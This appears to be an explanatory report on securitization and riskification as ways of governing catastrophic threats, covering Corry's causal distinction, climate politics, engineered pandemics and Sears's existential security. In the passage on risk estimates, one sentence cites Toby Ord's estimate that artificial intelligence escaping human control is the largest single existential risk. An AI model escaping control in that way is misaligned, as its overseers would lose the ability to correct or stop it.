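# Riskification and securitization: two ways of governing catastrophic threats

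## Security, risk and catastrophe: the background

Securitization and riskification are concepts from security studies, the part of international relations that deals with how states and other groups protect themselves. Both concern how people in authority talk about a danger and what that talk allows them to do. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival so convincingly that an audience accepts measures outside the normal rules of politics. The international relations scholar Olaf Corry introduced the term riskification in 2012. Riskifying an issue means presenting it in terms of the conditions that make harm possible, which call for lasting precautionary changes.

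Climate change can be described as a security threat or as a risk. One minister might tell parliament that warming threatens the country's survival and that ordinary procedure is too slow, then request special powers, perhaps to ration fuel or close power stations by decree. Another minister, with the same scientific reports, might describe warming as a standing risk that grows or shrinks with the way people build, farm and generate electricity. That minister would ask for a carbon price, stricter building codes and a flood-defense budget that later governments would have to keep funding.

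Barry Buzan of the London School of Economics weighed this choice for environmental problems in general. His colleague Ole Wæver, in the 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, quotes Buzan's view that making "producers, consumers, taxmen and economists" count environmental costs may achieve more than giving the state wartime-style emergency powers. The choice gets harder as the possible harm grows. If a danger could kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it, emergency powers might extend to almost everything people do, while a routine program might be far too small.

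### The Copenhagen School's theory of securitization

For most of the Cold War, security meant the military defense of the state. During the 1980s a growing number of scholars wanted it to cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well. Buzan and Wæver, whose circle at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute became known as the Copenhagen School, had doubts about this. Wæver argued that if security includes everything that can hurt people, it becomes a synonym for whatever is politically desirable. And because the word has long been associated with military defense, people who call pollution a security problem tend to hand it, unintentionally, to institutions that think in terms of threats, defense and the state.

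Wæver instead asked what people do when they say "security". The philosopher J. L. Austin had used the term speech act for utterances that change something in the world, such as saying "I do" at a wedding or naming a ship. On Wæver's account, saying "security" is also a speech act. An official who applies the word to a development claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

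In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned this idea into a general framework. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a military leader, declares that a referent object faces an existential threat. The referent object is the thing in danger that has a legitimate claim to survive. It is often a state, but it may be a nation's identity, an industry, the planetary climate or a single species. What counts as existential depends on the object. A state, for example, can cease to exist by losing its sovereignty even if every citizen lives. The actor then proposes exceptional measures, which break rules that would otherwise bind those taking them, and puts the case to an audience. The audience may be the public or a much smaller group of politicians, officers or business leaders.

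The framework places issues on a scale from non-political to political to securitized. Non-political issues are those that hardly anyone thinks the government should deal with. Political issues are handled through laws, budgets and ordinary debate, while securitized issues sit above or outside that debate. An issue's place on the scale has no fixed relation to the number of people it kills. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet since September 2001 governments have invoked terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

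An actor who presents an issue as an existential threat has made only a securitizing move. The move succeeds if the audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures. In a later definition quoted by Stritzel (2007), Buzan and Wæver use the word securitization only for successful moves. Success does not depend on whether the threat is real, since an audience can accept a false alarm or dismiss a real threat.

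Wæver's main example of failure is the collapse of the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe. For decades they had blocked unwelcome change by treating it as a threat to the survival of the system. In 1989, Wæver argues, this stopped working. Poor economic performance was part of the explanation, but these governments had long lacked public legitimacy. The new element was a loss of support within the elite, where nobody wanted to be the one to issue the call to order. This reading is persuasive, but Wæver offered it after the event and concedes that the collapse surprised speech-act analysts too.

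The same history explains much of Wæver's general preference for desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary political bargaining. His slogan for this was "less security, more politics!" Those in power can use the security label to take control of an issue, and can easily do so for their own ends. Under détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s and 1980s, Western governments tried to give Eastern ones fewer occasions to use the label by reassuring them about their survival, so that trade, travel and human rights could be negotiated.

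The slogan rests on Wæver's argument that security is not simply the good opposite of insecurity. In both conditions, people believe they have a security problem; they are secure if they have a response to it and insecure if they don't. People with no such problem would not describe their lives in terms of security at all, so maximizing security is a strange goal, even though most people assume that more of it is better. Wæver accepted that threatened states would go on using the concept, and wanted to limit its use rather than abolish it.

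The idea of a power that steps outside the rules has an older source in Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains his view that general laws cannot settle their own application, so some authority must decide. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt 1888 1985* quotes the famous statement of this view from his *Political Theology* of 1922: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". Critical Legal Thinking describes securitization theory as an inverted and critical version of this doctrine, since the Copenhagen School studies how leaders win the power to make exceptions and is wary of their having it.

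### Risk as a separate tradition

Hobson and Corry (2023) observe in *Existential security* that security has traditionally belonged to the state, while risk comes from insurance and private business. In *Inside the Ministry of Fear*, Schneider (2023) describes an early example of commercial risk, a contract made in Genoa on April 26, 1156, in which a ship's captain agreed to invest a sum of money in Valencia. The captain would keep a quarter of the profit, and the investor would receive the other three quarters, which the contract called the *resicum*. Religious rules forbade interest on loans, and a reward for bearing the danger of the voyage was a way around them.

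Advances in probability theory in the 17th century let merchants and insurers use records of past losses to estimate future ones, rather than bargain over each voyage in isolation. An insurer doesn't have to prevent any particular sinking if it knows roughly how many ships will sink in a year and collects enough from all the owners to compensate those who lose ships. It treats loss as a normal cost of trade, unlike a minister who declares that the nation's survival is at stake.

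The economist Frank Knight described the method's best-known limit in 1921. Schneider retells his example of a champagne maker. Some bottles burst during production, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the maker can add the loss to the price like the cost of labor. Knight called this kind of measurable chance "risk" and used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the chance. Schneider complains that the distinction has more or less disappeared since risk management spread beyond finance. British universities, for example, keep registers that rate the likelihood of a terrorist attack on campus from one to five, often by guesswork.

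The German sociologist Ulrich Beck saw a deeper problem than poor estimates. He used the phrase "risk society" for a stage of modernity in which technical and industrial progress itself creates potentially catastrophic dangers on a global scale. He claimed that these hazards escape the calculation and insurance that earlier industrial societies had relied on. Marine insurance works because ships sink often enough for insurers to estimate the odds, and because most owners lose nothing in a given year and can cover the losses of the rest. A nuclear accident may send fallout across borders and cause cancers decades later. Insurers have few earlier cases from which to work out a premium, and in the worst case hardly anyone is left unharmed to help pay for the losses.

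Beck took the hazards to be real and asked what they do to society. Post-structuralist scholars, many of whom follow the French philosopher Michel Foucault, start from the practice of calling things risks. They treat risk as a technique of government. Officials sort people and events into categories, attach a likelihood to each and decide whom to watch, insure or refuse. A court governs this way when it uses software to score how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and so does a university when it lists fires and attacks in a risk register. A high score can delay someone's parole even if the software is inaccurate. Schneider compares the modern notion of risk to what Foucault called an episteme, a way of seeing so familiar that it hardly needs explaining.

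None of this requires anyone to declare an emergency, so Foucault's followers see power at work in situations that would count as normal under the Copenhagen School's model. Hobson and Corry cite the worry of two of these followers, Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, that risk can turn security into a general politics of unease, in which protective measures multiply because some further harm is always possible.

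### Existential and global catastrophic risk

This report concerns the largest dangers. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its first standard definition, as a risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes that the category includes not only extinction but also a collapse from which humanity never recovers and some more esoteric dystopian scenarios.

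Global catastrophic risk is the wider term, covering very severe harm on a worldwide scale whether or not humanity would recover. Scholars disagree about the threshold, and Sundaram and Mani (2025) collect the main proposals in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation proposed the death of a tenth of the world's population, and in 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues raised this to a quarter, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. These numbers are all somewhat arbitrary, but the choice of threshold determines which events count. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people and perhaps 20 million, so it may meet the 10 million threshold but falls far short of a tenth of the population. The 1918 influenza killed 5.4 percent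 of humanity at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths. Sundaram and Mani find very few events in human history that reach a tenth, the clearest being the Black Death.

That leaves almost no record from which to calculate. The philosopher Toby Ord nonetheless estimated in 2020 that humanity has about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. The largest single source in his estimate is artificial intelligence that escapes human control, at one in ten. Ord acknowledges significant uncertainty, and critics call the figures subjective. Estimates for volcanoes differ widely. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes this century at one in 10,000, while Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilization at one in six. The figures differ partly because they measure different things, since civilization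 might well survive an eruption that threatened it. Still, in Knight's terms most of this is uncertainty, and nobody could set an insurance premium on it.

### Where the emergency model fits badly

The Copenhagen School modelled security on war. That model fits some catastrophic dangers, most obviously nuclear war, but others have no enemy. Wæver describes security as a field of contests of will, in which one side tries to force the other to submit, and repeats Buzan's point that environmental threats are generally unintentional. These threats may be just as serious, but there is nobody to deter or defeat. Looking for an enemy can also mislead, because people who expect threats to come from abroad pay less attention to their own country's part in the damage. Nathan Sears has since proposed a framework of "existential security" that makes humanity itself the referent object, and much then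 depends on who or what takes the enemy's place.

Time is another difficulty. A threat is urgent because it looms directly over its target, as Hobson and Corry put it, whereas risks can be uncertain and distant. Many of the people who would gain most from preventing a global catastrophe are not yet alive, so they can't be the audience for a speech act. Slow harms also tend to be overlooked. One widely used definition of global catastrophic biological risk refers to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". Sundaram and Mani see a bias in it, since researchers at Cambridge have asked whether a contagious chronic disease might qualify too.

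It can also be unclear what to act against, because a catastrophe can have several causes. In an analysis by Shahar Avin and colleagues that Sundaram and Mani summarize, an asteroid strike becomes a global catastrophe only if nobody has the technology to prevent the impact, the dust spreads over a large area, and the loss of sunlight then disrupts the world's food systems. Lara Mani and colleagues similarly found that even a volcanic eruption well short of the largest kind could do worldwide damage if it happened near a cluster of shipping lanes and submarine cables. Much of the danger in such cases comes from how people have arranged trade and food supply, which emergency powers aimed at the hazard would not change.

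Wars also end in what Wæver, following the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, describes as victory or defeat, and after either one a government can in principle give up its special powers. But volcanoes remain after an eruption, and so does the knowledge of how to build a warhead or engineer a pathogen once people have learned it. Exceptional measures against such dangers have no natural end date. The comparison with war can fit some cases of a hazard better than others. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, they could give governments a date of impact and, if a deflection worked, a date when the emergency ended, but the chance of another asteroid hitting Earth one day would be unchanged.

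## How riskification differs from securitization

Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) responds to a claim that had become common among security scholars, that risk is effectively the new security. Schmidthäussler and Niemann (2014), in *The Logic of EU Policy-Making on (Irregular) Migration*, quote an early version from Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, who in 2001 called risk thinking "the operative concept of Western security". The attacks of September 11 that year, and the later bombings in Madrid and London, seemed to confirm the claim. European governments fingerprinted asylum seekers, exchanged more data and tightened visa rules, all measures that officials had discussed for years. None of these measures was a defense against a particular attacker or had an obvious end date.

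According to Corry, the writers who made this claim thought that risk widens securitization. Exceptional measures become permanent, and governments use them against dangers that are potential, hypothetical or less than existential. That would be an important change in politics, but it is hard to fit with the Copenhagen School's theory, which defined securitization by an existential threat and by measures that break the rules. If a modest possible harm counts as the threat and a permanent database counts as the exception, scholars can find securitization in nearly any protective policy, even a fire code. They can then no longer use the term to identify when a government steps outside normal politics, which was its purpose.

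In 2010, Gruszczak found a growing emphasis on securitization at the EU's borders, based on evidence that included biometric checks, monitoring and the filtering of travelers to anticipate possible threats. Schmidthäussler and Niemann answer that these measures were mostly unexceptional and preventive, and protected rather vague objects from rather diffuse dangers. They think the idea of risk describes such a policy better than securitization does.

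Some scholars deliberately broadened the concept of securitization. Didier Bigo argued that it can happen without speech, through the daily routines of police officers, border guards and officials who profile people and calculate probabilities. This definition covers much of the power that a theory of dramatic declarations misses, but it makes emergency and routine hard to tell apart. The separation between security and risk scholars probably did not help. Karen Lund Petersen's *Risk analysis* (2012) describes two fields that had little contact until recently, with security studies housed in international relations and risk studies in sociology, economics and the natural sciences.

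In 2005, Rens van Munster proposed a typology that compared ways of doing security by how officials represent the danger, what measures they take and what they hope to achieve. It easily distinguishes a government that expects an invasion next week from one that screens all travelers because a few might be dangerous. Van Munster nonetheless treated the screening as a form of securitization, and in a 2009 book on EU immigration policy he still described expanding webs of control that end in a "permanent exception". Wæver, by contrast, has insisted that risk and securitization are separate. Corry agrees with Wæver and adds an account of what people do when they present something as a risk.

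### Direct and constitutive causes

Corry distinguishes threats from risks by how they cause harm. A threat is a direct cause, which produces the harm, while a risk is a constitutive cause, a condition that makes the harm possible. This differs from the intuitive view that a risk is a small or uncertain threat, such as an army that might be on the border in ten years.

If pirates board and sink a merchant ship, they are the direct cause of its loss. The constitutive causes might include a slow engine, an untrained crew and a route through an empty strait. None of these sinks the ship by itself, and the ship may use the strait safely for thirty years. In *Climate Risk and Climate Security*, a doctoral thesis that adapts Corry's model, Odeyemi (2021) adds that such conditions can be "material or discursive". Discursive conditions involve language and belief, such as the shipping company's assumption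 that there are no pirates left in the area.

Corry argues that securitization deals with direct causes, while riskification deals with constitutive causes, the conditions that let threats arise. He calls riskification a kind of "second-order" security politics because officials act on those conditions and may never deal with a threat itself.

The distinction between a direct cause of harm and a condition that makes harm possible does not depend on how large or likely the harm is. An asteroid heading towards Earth is a direct cause even if astronomers put the chance of impact at one in a thousand. The world's dependence on a few grain exporters is a condition that makes famine possible, however many people the famine might kill. Calling human extinction a risk, in Corry's sense, therefore does not mean that it is less serious than the things politicians call threats.

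The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann had distinguished risk from threat differently. In his view, people face a risk when the possible damage would follow from their own decisions, and a threat when they attribute it to something outside. This often gives the same answer as Corry's distinction. A family that builds a house on a flood plain has made a decision, and has also created a condition for losing the house. The two distinctions seem to give different answers for a new virus. Nobody decided that human immune systems should have no experience of it, but the lack of immunity is a condition that makes a pandemic possible. Luhmann could reply that once people know how to make vaccines, failing to prepare is also a decision. Corry's version is easier to use here because a government can keep vaccine factories ready without first settling who is responsible for the danger.

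### From causes to measures

What a government sees as the cause of a threat affects what it tries to change. It can send warships against pirates without changing the merchant ship, but if the problem is a slow ship with an untrained crew, the owner has to alter the ship and train the crew. In Odeyemi's summary of riskification, the safety of the referent object depends mainly on its own attributes and vulnerability, so people tend to look for solutions inside it. When they securitize, they defend the object against something outside it.

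A minister who securitizes an issue promises to protect the voters' way of life, and they mostly have to put up with the measures, whereas a minister who riskifies it tells them that their way of life is part of the problem and has to change. The change might be small, such as a new building code, but with a danger to the whole world it could extend to how countries grow food or produce electricity. Corry calls the resulting politics "long-term precautionary governance". Precaution means acting before anyone has established how likely the harm is or exactly how it would come about. A government that works on the conditions that make harm possible will usually have to act that early, since there may be no attacker to observe.

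The two approaches also differ in whether they can end. Drawing on a 2010 working paper by Corry, Schmidthäussler and Niemann explain that people following a security logic treat the threat as uncontrollable and therefore try to eradicate it. People following a risk logic treat the danger as something they can govern, and they never finish governing it. Warships can, at least in principle, defeat the pirates and go home, whereas crews need training for as long as ships sail. Claudia Aradau and van Munster describe risk as an attempt to "govern what appears to be ungovernable", and officials may attempt it even when the danger is severe and they know very little about it.

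Corry also hoped to clarify what counts as normal politics. The Copenhagen School had never listed the tools of normal politics, and described it mostly as what securitization interrupts. The table places ordinary politicization beside the two kinds of security politics. "Grammar" here means the pattern a statement must follow to count as a given kind of speech act, much as a promise has to be about the speaker's own future conduct.

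| | Politicization | Riskification | Securitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | People disagree about this issue and have to choose | Certain conditions make serious harm possible | An existential threat will destroy a referent object unless someone stops it |
| Political imperative | Bargain, decide and share out the costs | Change the conditions, including those within the referent object, and keep managing them | Defend the referent object and eliminate the threat |
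| Effects | Open argument, and decisions that a later majority can reverse | Lasting precautionary programs with no natural end | Permission to break rules, in principle until the threat has gone |

### An engineered pandemic

Suppose several governments learn how cheap it has become to make a dangerous virus. Companies already produce DNA to order, and experts warn that a skilled group could use it to build a pathogen that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects.

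One head of government announces on television that a hostile laboratory abroad is about to release such a virus. The leader says that tens of millions will die and that there is no time for inspections or a United Nations vote, and asks for authority to seize the laboratory now. The existential threat is the virus, the referent object is the population, and the exceptional measure is a raid on foreign territory, which international law would ordinarily forbid. If parliament agrees, the leader has securitized the issue. Once soldiers have seized the laboratory and destroyed the virus, the leader can declare the emergency over.

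In another country, the health minister explains what makes an outbreak possible without naming a laboratory. DNA synthesis is cheap, companies may ship DNA to customers they know little about, and a respiratory virus spreads easily in crowded rooms with stale air. The minister proposes a law that makes companies screen every order and customer, along with ventilation standards for schools and offices. Soldiers cannot finish this job, because someone has to keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date for as long as people can order DNA, and building inspectors will still be checking air filters decades from now. Nobody has to break a law, since parliament would pass a new one. The minister can also point out that cleaner air would reduce influenza even if no one ever engineers a virus.

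In a third country, politicians mostly argue about how much to spend on public health and who should pay. One party wants landlords to pay for ventilation, and another wants to fund it from general taxation. Biotechnology firms complain that compulsory screening will send their customers abroad. A hospital director says the same money would save more lives if spent on cancer treatment. Protecting people from the engineered virus is one priority among many, and whoever loses the vote can try again after the next election.

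All three countries could have started from the same scientific briefing. The raid would not stop the next group that orders DNA, and if the intelligence was wrong, it could start a conflict for no benefit. But screening DNA orders would not stop a state laboratory with its own synthesizers. A sensible government might want both measures, and its parliament would still have to debate the budget. The table can therefore be used to sort arguments and measures, but not to decide whether pandemics as such belong under security or under risk.

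The minister's speech is a riskification move and, like a securitization move, it can fail. Odeyemi suggests a test for success. In the UN climate negotiations, expert committees may agree to treat a problem as a security risk, but Odeyemi counts this as successful riskification only when the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member states, approves their decision. By the same standard, the health minister has riskified the pandemic only once parliament passes the screening law.

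### Corry's rereading of climate politics

Corry used the model to examine scholars' claim that governments and international bodies had securitized climate change. The claim was fairly new. Diez (2013), in *Securitising Climate Change*, recalls that in 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had judged environmental securitization unsuccessful. Over the next decade the link between the environment and security became much more prominent, and in 2007 the UN Security Council debated climate change. A debate in the world's highest security body could easily be taken as a sign that the issue had been securitized.

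Corry objects that analysts have to tell riskification from securitization by the kind of cause that speakers identify and the kind of action they want, not by the venue or the word "security." Diez quotes a sentence from a 2007 report by the peacebuilding organization International Alert as typical of the period. It describes "a heightened risk of violent conflict" as one effect of climate change. The sentence is about war, but it presents climate change as a condition that makes fighting more likely and mentions no army or enemy. In Corry's terms, that is much closer to riskification. The main policies, emissions targets and flood defenses, also fit riskification because they are long-term changes to how societies live, and governments mostly adopted them through ordinary laws and treaties.

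*Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) also reports that apocalyptic images of climate change "rarely result in exceptional or extraordinary measures" and instead advance risk management. However, it concludes that everyday risk management depends on such large-scale securitization in the background.

Corry's rereading is a convincing criticism of loose usage, but it is harder to say how much it proves about climate politics. We would expect no emergency powers if leaders had riskified the issue, but also if they had tried to securitize it and their audiences had refused, which would be a failed securitizing move. To tell the difference, a researcher has to examine what the speakers asked for before looking at what they got. A president who demands emergency powers and receives a modest carbon tax has failed at securitization, even if the tax looks like risk management afterwards.

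### The advantages and dangers of risk politics

Corry says that risk politics has its own advantages and dangers, and he does not present riskification as simply the better choice. The model makes it fairly easy to see where these advantages and dangers would come from.

One advantage of riskification is that it needs no enemy, so a government can use it for volcanoes, accidents and the side effects of its own economy. It also doesn't require suspending the rules. Odeyemi notes that many scholars fear a successful securitization of climate change would lead to drastic and undemocratic measures. A program of building codes and carbon prices is less likely to do so. Because riskification's measures address underlying conditions, one program can reduce harm from several sources. The ventilation standards, for example, would work against a natural virus, a laboratory leak and a deliberate release.

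The most obvious danger of riskification is that its measures have no clear end. Emergency powers at least prompt people to ask when they will end. Nobody can say when DNA screening or border surveillance will have served its purpose, so a bad program may last as long as a good one. The scope of riskification is also hard to limit, since almost anything can be a condition for some harm. A government worried about engineered viruses could start with DNA companies and move on to university biology courses, scientific journals and the private messages of graduate students, with a plausible reason for each step.

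Attention to the vulnerable object can also turn into suspicion of particular people. Schmidthäussler and Niemann report Beck's warning that a group others define as risky is in danger of exclusion. Risk assessment gives everyone a level of risk instead of dividing people into friends and enemies. An enemy can surrender or make peace, but it is less clear what an individual can do about a high risk score, even though scoring people sounds gentler than calling them enemies.

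*Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security* (Odeyemi, 2021) lists two common criticisms of the framework. The first is that riskifying climate change may be counterproductive. The second is that the logics of risk and threat intersect, so scholars should not study climate change as a security risk at the expense of studying it as a threat. The second criticism challenges the causal distinction on which the rest of the model depends.

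### A case that fits both sides

The hostile laboratory might instead be less far along. It might have collected dangerous viruses and the equipment to alter them, while its government has not decided to make a weapon and may never do so. The laboratory would then be a condition that makes an attack possible, so the case counts as riskification when judged by its cause. In every other respect it is securitization, because the laboratory is foreign, possibly hostile and easy to locate, and a raid would break international law, leave the raiding country's own society unchanged and aim to remove the danger for good.

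The American and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by what Iraq might do with weapons it was supposed to possess. Preventive war uses extreme measures against a possibility, and scholars have trouble classifying it. Odeyemi's table puts both preventive war and the precautionary principle under securitization, even though it adapts Corry's work, which links precaution with risk. The difficulty probably arises because "precaution" describes how early someone acts and on how little evidence, and these can be the same whether a government bombs a laboratory or installs air filters.

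Nuclear deterrence is a mismatch in the other direction. During the Cold War, American leaders had no doubt that Soviet missiles could directly destroy their country. By Corry's criterion this was a threat, and it was an existential one. But once both sides had large arsenals, neither could eliminate the other's, and they managed the danger for decades with annual budgets, patrols, a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and arms control treaties. A defender of the model could argue that deterrence was an emergency that had hardened into routine, but if so, permanence is not a reliable sign of risk politics.

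The cases suggest that Corry's model combines three distinctions that usually agree but don't have to: what kind of cause is involved, whether a government changes its own society or acts against an outsider, and whether it expects to finish the task. The distinctions agree on pirates and on untrained crews, but they conflict on preventive war and deterrence, where an analyst who checks only one of them will get a misleading answer.

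Another difficulty with the causal distinction is that what people call a cause depends on what they regard as normal. Philosophers often illustrate this with a fire. If someone strikes a match in a barn, people say that the match caused the fire and treat the oxygen in the air as a mere condition. But if air leaks into a chamber that engineers keep free of oxygen so that they can safely produce sparks inside, people say that the leak caused the fire. The chemistry is the same in both places, but oxygen is normal in the barn and abnormal in the chamber. Likewise, as long as no one expects DNA companies to screen their orders, people treat an unscreened shipment as a background condition. Once the law requires screening, a company that ships the parts of a virus to an unknown buyer looks much more like a cause of what follows. A successful riskification can therefore create new direct causes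 and new people to blame.

This problem is less serious for Corry's theory, which classifies speech acts rather than dangers. Speakers have to choose which part of a situation to emphasize, and their choice is usually visible in the text. A country that buys its gas from an unfriendly neighbor can blame the neighbor or its own dependence. Judge and Maltby (2017), in *European Energy Union?*, found that Britain and Poland constructed gas security according to different logics. The distinction between direct and constitutive causes is good enough to classify what a minister says about gas or viruses, even when the facts would support either description.

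Even then the classification takes judgment. Schmidthäussler and Niemann analyzed 53 documents, mostly from 2005 to 2011, that were from or linked to the website of Frontex, the EU's border agency. They chose irregular migration because they most expected to find securitization there. They used separate indicators, such as how concrete the threat was, whether it came from outside, how long the measures would last and whether they broke any norms, so they could register mixtures that a single question about causes would miss. They found evidence of both logics, but risk was dominant and threats played what they call a "surprisingly marginal role" in the documents. Different kinds of migrants seemed to fall under different logics.

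One would expect calm, managerial language on an agency's public website, so the result may reflect how the EU presents border control more than what happens at the border. The result also depends partly on the coding. Schmidthäussler and Niemann count surveillance as a conventional measure, and thus as a sign of risk, because it can become part of everyday political practice. A follower of Bigo could treat the same surveillance as securitization by routine and reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same documents.

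## The case for treating catastrophe as a security threat

Securitization scholars have mostly been wary of adding to the list of security threats. In *Existential Security: Towards a Security Framework for the Survival of Humanity* (2020), Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, argued for adding the largest dangers. Hobson and Corry call it the first account in the study of existential risk to define security explicitly and turn it into a policy framework.

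Sears used the term "anthropogenic existential threats" for dangers of human origin that could cause at least the collapse of civilization and at most human extinction. Typical examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. The emergency model fits these threats a little better than it fits existential risk in general, which also includes volcanoes and asteroids, because the danger always comes from something people are doing and could in principle stop, even if, as with climate change, nobody intends the harm.

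### Planetary destruction and national protection

Sears argued that the means of destruction are now planetary, while the means of protection are still national. For most of history, a state with a strong army and reliable allies could hope to keep its people alive whatever happened elsewhere, but thermonuclear weapons and long-range missiles ended that hope. *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* (Considine, 2025) explains that these weapons gave certain states the power to kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, but left those states unable to protect their own citizens from the same fate. Neutrality doesn't help much either, because a country with no nuclear weapons and no enemies could still starve if smoke from cities burning elsewhere blocked enough sunlight to ruin its harvests.

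In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), Sears argued that the "forces of destruction" have outgrown the "modes of protection" that governments rely on, such as war and the balance of power. They have also outgrown the nation-state and the doctrine of self-help, under which each state looks after its own survival. The wording recalls Marx, who thought that an economy's productive forces could outgrow the society built around them. Sears called the new condition survival interdependence, because no state can secure its own future unless humanity survives.

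Sears argues from a definition that extinction is a matter of security rather than, say, public health or environmental regulation. He defines security as protecting some referent object from threats to its survival, and Hobson and Corry quote his claim that this logic "is unchanged by variation in its empirical content". If a state deserves such protection, humanity deserves it at least as much, since every state depends on humanity. Sears took the rest of the grammar of security, including exceptional measures, from the Copenhagen School, but he did not share Wæver's general preference for moving issues out of security. He thought that security was attainable and desirable, and that calling existential threats security issues would give them an importance they lack in ordinary politics.

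### Existential, national and human security

In Sears's account of existential security, the referent object is humankind and the core value is its survival. The main dangers are anthropogenic. The main security actors are nation-states and global political institutions, so the framework does not depend on a world government. The means are mutual restraint, resilience and "comprehensive capabilities", a term that presumably covers more than armed force. The time frame is intergenerational, so policy also protects people who are not yet born.

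Restraint and resilience are unusual in a theory of emergency because neither requires an enemy, and a government can usually pursue both without breaking any rules. States practice mutual restraint when they agree not to build certain things, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have done. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, keep working and recover, which a government might improve by storing grain or keeping spare parts for the power grid.

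A national security adviser who learns that engineered viruses have become cheap to make will probably ask which rivals might use them and how to protect one country. The adviser might then recommend a defensive research program that rivals mistake for a weapons program and try to match. Sears warned that treating existential threats as national security problems could make them worse, and this kind of arms race is probably the clearest way that could happen.

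The human security approach aims to protect individuals and communities rather than states, and covers hunger, disease and repression as well as violence. Its proponents would worry about the virus whoever made it. But they are concerned with so many harms that they might not give extinction special priority, and they mostly think about people alive now. An adviser working for existential security would ask what every government, including the adviser's own, has to give up so that nobody makes the virus, and how people everywhere could survive an outbreak if someone did.

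### Urgency, resources and the priority of survival

Ordinary politics relies heavily on correcting mistakes. A government that spends too little on flood defenses may spend more after a flood, and voters can replace one that doesn't. Human extinction would leave no voters, and a collapse of civilization might leave no government able to act on the lesson. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, quotes the international relations scholar Campbell Craig, who argues that once the great powers have fought a nuclear war, they cannot reach the compromise that would have prevented it.

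This is a strong argument for acting early but a weaker one for acting outside the rules, since a government can also act early by passing a law. Advocates of emergency powers must also show that the ordinary process would take longer than the time available, and for most existential threats nobody knows how much time that is.

Money is a more practical reason to securitize. A government that pays to make a pandemic less likely bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people, who can't vote for it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the expense to others. Security is one of the few areas in which governments routinely spend large sums preparing for events they hope will never happen, so an official who gets a danger treated as a security threat may secure a larger budget for it than any health ministry could.

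Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk writes in *Nathan Sears* (2023) that securitization may be necessary to make states act and cooperate. Belfield also calls it a dangerous move that leaders could use to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. Agreement among the great powers that something threatens everyone does not guarantee results. They agreed that biological weapons were such a threat, but Belfield doubts that the resulting convention succeeded, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

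Treating a threat as a security matter also means ranking survival above other goods. In the pandemic example, the hospital director who preferred cancer treatment to ventilation would be right in most years. Preparation for unlikely disasters tends to lose such comparisons in each annual budget, even though a disaster with a one in 500 chance of happening each year has about an 18 percent chance of happening within a century. Securitizing the threat removes it from that yearly competition. The realist scholar Kenneth Waltz defended the same ranking for states, arguing that they can safely pursue other goals only if their survival is assured. The argument may be even stronger for humanity, because its future could contain billions or even trillions of lives.

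Nobody could apply this ranking strictly, though. Almost any research on viruses has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a government that refused to trade survival against anything would have to ban most of it, including vaccine research. Money spent on one existential threat is also unavailable for others. Officials would still have to decide how much danger is too much and which danger to address first, comparisons that securitization was supposed to avoid. The priority of survival makes more sense as a rule to give extinction very heavy weight, which a finance ministry could follow without declaring an emergency.

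Considine objects, more basically, that survival is not a neutral value. Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons both appeal to it, and nuclear-armed states use it to justify having the weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. Sears could reply that the court was considering the survival of the wrong referent object. But the governments that claim to value survival most have so far taken it as a reason to threaten annihilation, and a new referent object would not by itself change their minds.

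### Nuclear war as an existing emergency

Rhys Lewis-Jones, a doctoral researcher at Cardiff University, applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons and argues that humanity is already in an "emergency condition", even without a crisis, because the weapons exist, the great powers have prepared to use them, and nobody can guarantee that deterrence will keep working. In Lewis-Jones's view, deterrence relies on "nuclear luck", a phrase borrowed from the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas.

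Much of the argument depends on how a war between great powers would go. Lewis-Jones cites a wargame about Taiwan by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In three of its 15 rounds, a war between the United States and China ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. This suggests that the people running such a war could find it hard to keep it from becoming nuclear. It doesn't mean that the chance of nuclear war is one in five, because every round began with a war that may never happen, and the organizers set out to study how deterrence fails.

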